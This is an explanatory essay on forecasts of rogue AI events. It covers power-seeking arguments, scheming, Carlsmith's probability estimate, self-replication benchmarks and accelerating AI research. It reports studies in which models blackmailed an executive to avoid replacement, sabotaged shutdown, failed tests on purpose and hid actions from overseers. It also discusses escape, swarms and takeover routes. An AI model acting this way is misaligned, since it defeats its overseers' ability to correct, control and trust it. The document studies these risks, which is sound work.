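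Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that certain means are useful for a very wide range of goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats the standard example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Almost any goal therefore gives an agent some reason to keep running. Bengio imagines an AI that turns most of the planet into a computer to work better on the goal people gave it.

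The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks AI differs from other dangerous technology because a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The signs would be that an agent collects accounts, permissions or computing power its task doesn't need, and interferes with attempts to stop it. A single case is weak evidence, because an agent that asks for more memory may simply need it. The same pattern across many unrelated tasks would be much stronger evidence.

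### Scheming

Scheming begins when training leaves a system with an aim that differs from its developer's and extends beyond the current task. The system also needs to know that it is an AI and whether it is being trained or has been deployed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this knowledge, called situational awareness, among the preconditions for catastrophe. The system works out that the developer would retrain or withdraw it if it openly defied them, so it does what the developer wants, passes the tests and is deployed. When supervision weakens or its access grows, it acts on its own aim.

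Carlsmith calls this "a fairly specific behavior". The system has to care about what happens after its release, gain enough from being released, and hide its deception from developers who will probably be looking for it. He also thinks a schemer could behave well long after its release, perhaps until other misaligned systems had caused so much disruption that cooperating no longer served its goals.

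Scheming is the hardest of these routes to observe, because a system that schemes patiently produces the same test results as a well-behaved one. A clean record is therefore only limited reassurance. Researchers might still catch a system behaving worse when it believes nobody is watching, or deliberately failing a test because a high score would bring restrictions. Its written reasoning might also reveal the scheming.

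### People who set a system loose

Bengio thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI is a person building a destructive system on purpose, which requires no mistake in training. Someone could do this once the method is public and the hardware is cheap enough. He lists anger at injustice, hatred and psychotic episodes among the possible motives. People with such motives already exist, but few of them have the means to kill on a large scale. A nuclear bomb, for example, takes huge capital and expertise. Safeguards in the model might not stop them. Bengio noted in 2023 that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months.

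In a case of misuse, investigators would look for instructions asking for harm, or for a copy of a model altered to remove its safeguards. Misuse could still turn into a rogue AI event. If a criminal told an agent to rob one bank and it took over a hospital's computers to get more processing power, even the criminal might have wanted to stop it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

While working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith wrote a report estimating the probability that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

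The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. They also understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve. These are the "advanced agents" in the table. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

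| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building advanced agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
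| 4. Some deployed ones seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

His doubts about premise 2 come mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do the work and nobody will need advanced agents. On premise 3, he expects perfect alignment to be very difficult. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release.

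Premise 4 holds only if the world ignores warnings, since he expects "a good number of warning shots" before AI does damage on that scale. He puts the damage at about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than humans losing control of the world. Governments and companies could respond with recalls, new laws or bans, as some countries cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents. These measures might fail if AI improved very quickly, or if safer systems were so much less useful that cautious companies fell behind.

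The estimate is the product of the premises' probabilities, so changing one of them by some factor changes the result by the same factor. Doubling premise 3 to 80 per cent gives 10.3 per cent. Raising premise 1, that advanced agents are coming, to 100 per cent gives only 7.9 per cent. Lowering premise 5 to 5 per cent gives 0.6 per cent. If the first four premises had already come true, Carlsmith's last two figures would imply a 38 per cent chance of catastrophe. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

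Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* summarises the review by the forecasting company Good Judgment that produced the superforecasters' figures. The superforecasters thought alignment was harder than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their first four medians gives about a 10 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI, not far below his 14 per cent. Most of the disagreement is about whether that damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, which they gave a 5 per cent chance and he gave 40. Their overall estimate was 1 per cent.

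Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, but he didn't move far towards the superforecasters' view. The written arguments had not persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to trust superforecasters on questions so remote. He also regards premise 6 as largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record carries less weight.

Carlsmith had already raised his estimate to over 10 per cent by then, in a note he added to the report in May 2022. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and doesn't depend on the six premises, so it isn't quite a revision of the earlier one. He was then joining one of those companies, Anthropic, to help write the guidelines for its model's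 character.

### Does multiplying the premises mislead?

A common complaint is that a long chain of premises almost automatically produces a low number. People hesitate to assign any premise a probability as high as 98 per cent, so each additional premise lowers the product. When judging a later premise, they also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really come true.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, given the first three premises, the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful world, premise 4 has a 30 per cent chance and premise 5 then has a 10 per cent chance. In a careless world, the figures are 100 and 70 per cent. The plain averages are Carlsmith's 65 and 40 per cent. But if a trillion dollars of damage has occurred, the world is probably a careless one, and the chance of premise 5 should rise to

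(0.5 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1) / 0.65 ≈ 56 per cent.

Someone who kept to 40 per cent would get a final answer of 5.1 per cent instead of 7.2. This mistake is easy to make, though there is no sign that Carlsmith made it. The superforecasters may have made a similar one. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the 1 per cent they gave for the whole argument. However, the product of a group's medians needn't match its overall figure, even if every member is consistent.

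Other critics object to the direction of the argument. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* complains that the report asks how we might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when it could ask how we would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review compares this with a complaint by the AI researcher Nate Soares that things may go wrong in many separate ways. If safety required four things to go right, each with an 85 per cent chance given the others, the chance of safety would be only 52 per cent. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* wrote that a 5 per cent risk means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence".

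Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, a laboratory might deploy a dangerous system by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. To test whether the number of premises affected the result, he also reduced the six to three, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. This check isn't very strong because, as he admits, he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six.

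But a short argument can overstate the risk by hiding how many things have to happen. Carlsmith has a general sense that detailed stories about the future tend to be wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He also says that he discusses AI mostly with friends and colleagues, who are heavily selected for being worried about it. His estimates for each step might therefore all be too high, and multiplying them would compound the error, just as it would if they were all too low.

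### Do most aims make power worth seeking?

Some philosophers criticize the reasoning behind premises 3 and 4. Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse. The first, which he doesn't dispute, is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue power. The catastrophe argument depends on a third, even stronger claim, that these agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

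His example is money, which would help with many of his own goals. He wouldn't necessarily rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI could likewise have some use for power and still care about other things enough not to seize it. Slight misalignment isn't enough to remove those restraints. For example, a system that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned, but it wouldn't need to take over the world.

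The mathematical case for power-seeking comes mainly from theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent moving between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. The power of a state s is defined as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s by following the best plan. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which is subtracted because power concerns the future. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and is higher the more the agent values later rewards. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite.

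Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. In a simple case, an agent can enter a shutdown state and stay there, or keep running and settle in whichever of three other states it prefers. If we shuffle four different rewards among these four states, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements, and a patient agent would keep running in the rest. From results like this, they conjectured that such agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

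One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. That would explain why an AI that aimed to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would have that aim.

He also thinks that counting states proves too much. Suppose the developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If there are 30 such states and three others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 30 out of 33 cases. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever, so developers could easily make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, we can learn little about shutdown from the number of states either.

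His remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, so what it would do with shuffled goals is weak evidence of how it will act. This seems the most serious of the three objections, because developers don't pick goals at random. Training could make power-seeking much less common than the theorems suggest, or more common if it rewards agents for getting past obstacles.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers what rationality alone would lead an agent with random desires to do. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. These biases can conflict, because gaining options usually makes the future less predictable. When a commenter raised a particular case, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. According to Thorstad's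 account of Gallow's work, disempowering humanity could even reduce the agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. One weakness is that Gallow draws the agent's desire for each possible world independently, while a real agent would presumably value similar worlds similarly.

Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the argument for instrumental convergence depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts of promotion don't support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

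Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He models an agent that makes choices in a decision tree to get the best expected outcome, and he doesn't assume that it collects rewards state by state, as Turner's agents do. He finds that if the agent's final goals are random, power is useful for most of them. But he also proves that some sets of options can't be ranked by power. For example, whether a fortune or a large network of contacts would give an agent more power may depend on what the agent wants, so the theory can't predict which it would choose. The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives.

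Tarsney's result suggests that the power-seeking argument applies better to a distant superintelligence than to the agents of the next few years, which are unlikely to have a chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad's criticism also concerns catastrophe. He accepts that some reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation may occur and escape detection, which would be enough for a smaller event.

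### What a smaller event needs

Very little of Carlsmith's argument has to be true for a rogue AI event to happen before 2032. The event requires an agent that can act through tools and someone to run it. Companies were selling such agents by 2026, so weak versions of premises 1 and 2 were already true. The agent doesn't have to outperform the best humans at anything or understand what it could achieve with power over people.

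Premise 3 is also stronger than necessary. It compares how hard it is to build safe and unsafe systems, but a smaller event only requires one system to go wrong in one situation, perhaps during a test before release. Premises 4 to 6 aren't needed, because reward hacking would be enough, even if the system had no aim beyond finishing the task.

The number of opportunities also matters far more here. Suppose an agent takes a consequential, unauthorised action once in every million tasks, and people give such agents ten million tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such action is

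1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995 per cent.

The figures are invented, and real failures tend to cluster because copies of a model share its faults. But the figures show how someone could believe, without contradiction, that agents are very reliable, that a smaller event is nearly certain, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money and seize control of infrastructure in increasingly severe failures, and that people will eventually contain them. Many of those failures would count as rogue AI events.

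### Laboratory evidence

Thorstad thinks examples like the tomato agent are poor evidence about modern systems, because language models interpret instructions as people intend them. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. However, a model's answer about what it would do may not match what it does when it has tools and a reason to misbehave.

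*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. In one experiment, each model managed email at a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American industry. It read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system with a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, so knowing what people want isn't enough to guarantee good behaviour.

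The experiment left the model few ways other than blackmail to protect its goal, and presented the threat close to the information it could use for blackmail. A model trained on many stories might treat the affair as a cue for what should happen next. Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This could mean that models behave better when they judge that they may be in a test, in which case tests would make them look safer than they are. The result doesn't prove this, because the runs were grouped by the model's own statements and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

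The results also depend on what researchers count as blackmail. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later study of what happens to models when training rewards misbehaviour, uses a version of this test with strict scoring rules. The model has to contact the person and imply that it will leak the information unless they comply. Considering blackmail doesn't count, and neither does passing the information to somebody else without making a threat. The test therefore wouldn't count an agent that told the whole company about the affair, though its developer would probably have wanted to stop it.

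Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on a 2025 study called *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The study measured how often models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. In one test, a model read that it would not be deployed if it did too well on chemistry questions, which gave it a reason to fail them on purpose. The researchers then trained the models to reason about written rules against covert action. Across a wide set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduces covert action. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

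Experiments on shutdown show how difficult it is to identify a motive. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 with that instruction. The sabotage could be self-preservation, or the model may have learned in training to get past whatever stops it from finishing a task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), and the resistance disappeared when they told the models clearly that shutdown took priority over the problems. Their results suggest that the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more.

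An agent that misunderstands its instructions can still do something its developer would have stopped, so a forecaster doesn't always need to know the motive. The forecaster does need to know how often agents in ordinary use face situations like the ones in the experiments, which staged experiments can't show. If one real task in a million resembled Anthropic's experiment, a 96 per cent blackmail rate would mean roughly one case per million tasks. The models tested in 2025 are also old by the standards of the field, so their rates may be too high or too low for the agents now in use.

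## Why do some people expect it by the early 2030s?

Experiments like these show how particular models behaved when researchers put them in difficult situations. People who expect a serious rogue AI event within a few years usually rely more on how fast the models are changing.

Their argument is roughly that agents can handle longer and longer tasks, so people leave them alone for longer. Agents also do more of the research that produces the next generation of AI, which speeds up everything else. On this view, they will soon have the skills to keep running on computers that their developer doesn't control, while safeguards improve more slowly than the agents do. Unlike Carlsmith's argument, this one can hold even if one step is wrong. For example, an agent can break into a stranger's server without having done any AI research. More severe events require more of the steps to be true.

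### Longer tasks

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also completed, and treats the time the people needed as a measure of difficulty. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. In a simple version of the calculation, a model with horizon h completes a task that takes a person time t with probability

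p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, the model only reaches 80 per cent success on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours, since it may finish in minutes. Nor does it mean that the model can do whatever a person does in a working day.

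METR's original plot, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. Growth has been faster since 2024, and recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which is a factor of eight each year. At this rate, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would need seven doublings, or 28 months, to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. Longer horizons matter for rogue AI because an agent that can work through a week-long project could break into a computer system, install a copy of itself and delete the records, while one that loses track of its task after ten minutes can't do much before somebody checks on it.

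The formula assumes that making a task ten times longer always makes it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive, but not the growth beyond 30 minutes.

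Also, if a model completes nearly every task in the set, testers know that its time horizon is long but not how long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some skills were still improving exponentially, but the models did badly on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

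One reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics. The choice of a research direction is much harder to score. But software can usually check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so this weakness is less reassuring about break-ins.

### AI that does AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used METR's trend to estimate when AI will reach a milestone it calls "automated coder". At that point, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

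With new data, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he required of an automated coder, at 80 per cent success, from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They began to use other measures, including how much AI speeds up the companies' own programmers.

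METR published much stronger evidence on 5 November, from an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the benchmark performance of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

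In August, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder, but their forecast for it is now earlier than their April forecast for the automated coder.

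They reached this date by several methods, most of which give 2027 and one mid-2028. The methods are not independent. Several start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would affect every result based on it.

The public also can't check much of that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR's overall range for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training without people.

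Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This can be consistent with a much smaller effect on progress. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction f of the research process by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest as it was. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

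1 / ((1 − f) + f/12).

This comes to 1.7 if f is about 45 per cent. Even if AI did that 45 per cent instantly, the total would only rise to about 1.8, because the remaining work would take as long as before. Further acceleration therefore depends on AI taking over more of the process. METR saw no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next year, but a bottleneck may be hard to recognise in advance.

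The most dramatic forecasts assume that the acceleration will compound, as each model helps to build the next one sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows why. If the pace of research took 12 months to double, and each further doubling took half as long as the last, the next doublings would take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and all the remaining doublings, however many, would fit into 12 months. But if good ideas became harder to find and each doubling still took a year, the pace in two years would be only four times as high. We can't really tell from one year of data which of these will happen.

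In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a slowdown. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. All these dates fall several years before the end of 2031, so these events could happen much later than forecast and still happen by then.

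Automated research would also give AI systems more chances to act without permission. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that such research could weaken human oversight and make misalignment harder to spot. Agents doing research might sabotage safety work or secretly run copies of a model, and they could do either without leaving the company's servers.

### Surviving outside the developer's systems

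An agent that escapes has to keep running somewhere. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, breaks autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, acquiring money or other resources, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

How hard this is depends heavily on whether the developer has published the model's weights. A company keeps the weights of its best models on guarded servers, and an agent would have to copy them out before it could run anywhere else. If the weights are published, the agent can download them. It still has to pay for powerful computers with money it has earned or stolen, and open accounts without arousing suspicion. To survive when a hosting company closes one of these accounts, it needs another copy running elsewhere.

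Black and colleagues tested five leading models and found that they succeeded at many components of self-replication but did not yet pose a credible threat of it. Models have improved a good deal since. In controlled settings, success on the institute's replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. Those settings don't include a hosting company's fraud department or police trying to find the agent, so the figure is not the probability that an agent would survive in the real world.

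An unreliable agent could still succeed if it made many attempts. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. But with 20 independent attempts, it would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would hardly be independent, because one good defence could stop all of them, and an early failure might alert the defenders.

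Staying alive may be harder than getting started. Let r be the number of new copies that each copy produces in a month, and d the rate at which people shut copies down. The population then grows roughly as

N(t) = N(0) × e^((r − d)t).

Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy if they remove copies faster than the remaining ones can pay for replacements. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, thinks the cost of computing gives defenders an advantage. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes him calling it "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked machines, runs almost free on its victims' devices, but AI agents also need a model and somewhere to run it. The provider of a commercial model can cut them off, and somebody has to pay for the computers that run an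 open one. Agents that could take over data centres unnoticed would escape this constraint, but that is much harder than hijacking home routers.

### The scenarios for 2026 and 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, combines most of these developments. In it, AI agents automate coding and then AI research during 2027, which leads to superintelligence by the end of the year. The US and China race each other, and the leading systems show signs of misalignment that their developers find hard to act on.

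In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared their scenario with events. Measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. The feedback from AI to research therefore seems to have started earlier than they predicted, although general progress had been slower.

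Ånestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline (May 2025) branches off from *AI 2027* in the middle of 2026. In this scenario, a developer releases the weights of a capable model, and people set copies loose with money and instructions. By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running. About 70 per cent earn money, 20 per cent conduct cyberwarfare for states, 7 per cent pursue miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent try to do damage. Governments can't remove them all without shutting down most data centres. The population reaches about a million in early 2027, after a stronger model leaks. In October 2027 the most advanced AI learns that its developer plans to replace it with a safer one, and escapes.

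There was no public sign of such a population by November 2026. Some rogue agents could be running undetected, but 100,000 of them would be hard to miss. In the scenario, they cause a brief panic, and governments set up teams to hunt them. Agents did go rogue in the summer of 2026, but the best-known cases came from AI companies' own tests. None of those cases required a public release of weights or a population of agents that paid for itself.

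Slower progress probably explains part of the miss. At 75 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's mid-2026 models would arrive around November, and at 65 per cent, early in 2027. The forecast was also for very fast growth. The number of copies would have to double every nine days to go from one to 100,000 in five months. Even starting from 1,000, it would have to double about every 23 days, while governments were shutting copies down.

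Another problem is that Ånestrand's story depends on many people being willing to give up control. Criminals do use open models, and Anthropic told Sabin that some had switched to them after running into Claude's safeguards. But a thief usually has good reason to keep control of software that earns him money, and a state has even more reason to keep control of its cyberweapons. The scenario may still happen later than predicted, but better models alone wouldn't give people a reason to give up control.

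### Slow safeguards and a warning about the internet

The claim that safeguards lag is harder to measure than the others. For example, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development by the time AI doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026 it said its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. A safeguard tied to a threshold can come too late if the company realises only months afterwards that it has crossed the threshold.

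In an earlier study, METR looked at "rogue deployments", in which agents run inside a company without its permission. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes METR as expecting these to become substantially more robust "in the coming months", which presumably means harder for the company to find and shut down.

The most widely reported warning came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had told them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could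 take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's window of March to September 2027 is for when a swarm might be capable of this. He was not predicting that one would do it. For that to happen, a company would also have to build such a swarm, leave it misaligned and fail to contain it.

Security specialists whom Sabin interviewed mostly rejected the literal claim. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called taking over the entire internet nearly impossible, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any number of such plots if they don't have to show how they would come about. Sabin also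 notes that OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test with their safety classifiers off, so their behaviour is weak evidence about agents in ordinary use.

Others thought a lesser version was realistic. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said persistent swarms could already cause billions in damage by compromising just a few widely used software providers. Such damage is closer to the events in most forecasting questions than control of the internet is, so the objections to Amodei's largest claim have little bearing on whether a rogue AI could do a billion dollars' worth of damage.

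Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down, but neither endorsed his whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. If governments adopted and enforced such limits, the early dates would become less likely, even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

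### The case for later dates

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century. AGI loosely means AI that can match or surpass people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, but the survey used a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts also answered before METR's report on Anthropic, so some might now give an earlier date.

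The most direct challenge to the early forecasts comes from data on how AI companies use their own agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark trends with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and the ones agents can handle are much shorter. From June to October 2026, the length of task that agents could complete 80 per cent of the time in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam says the gap is widening every month.

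Forecasts that start from time horizons may be too early, possibly by years, because tests tend to include tasks with a clear beginning and an answer that software can check, while much of a researcher's job is deciding what to try. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Naam's data and METR's report may both be accurate, since they cover different companies and measure different things. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Also, if people break the work into short pieces and check the results, agents could speed up research considerably without completing long tasks alone. METR found that much of the acceleration at Anthropic came from this kind of assistance. Progress could then be fast while people still supervised most of the work,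 and the later steps of the argument would be less certain.

According to The Korea Times, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds early signs of relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". It came out early in 2026, before that summer's incidents.

### Which events need AGI?

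Much of the disagreement about dates is over when AGI or something more capable will arrive, but many rogue AI events require neither. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server needs to be good at hacking and willing to go beyond its task, but it can be bad at designing experiments or judging philosophical arguments. Tricking a customer out of $500 takes even less skill.

An AI could also copy itself to 50 computers without being AGI, especially if a person has supplied an open model and some money. The late-2026 agents Ånestrand describes hack about as well as human professionals but can't automate AI research. To survive for years against governments and hosting companies, they would need to be more reliable and find a steady income, but they still wouldn't have to match people at everything.

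Whether an agent causes a billion dollars of damage depends as much on its target as on its abilities. A mediocre agent inside a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals could do more harm than a highly capable one on an isolated computer. Amodei's botnet would require far greater skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses across many kinds of network. A system that is superhuman at hacking but ordinary at much else might have that skill.

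To take permanent control from humanity, an AI would have to deal with armies, factories and people who change their tactics. Unless people helped it, it would probably need abilities at least as broad as AGI's. The chance of a takeover by the early 2030s therefore depends heavily on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050.

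## What have AI systems done without authorisation so far?

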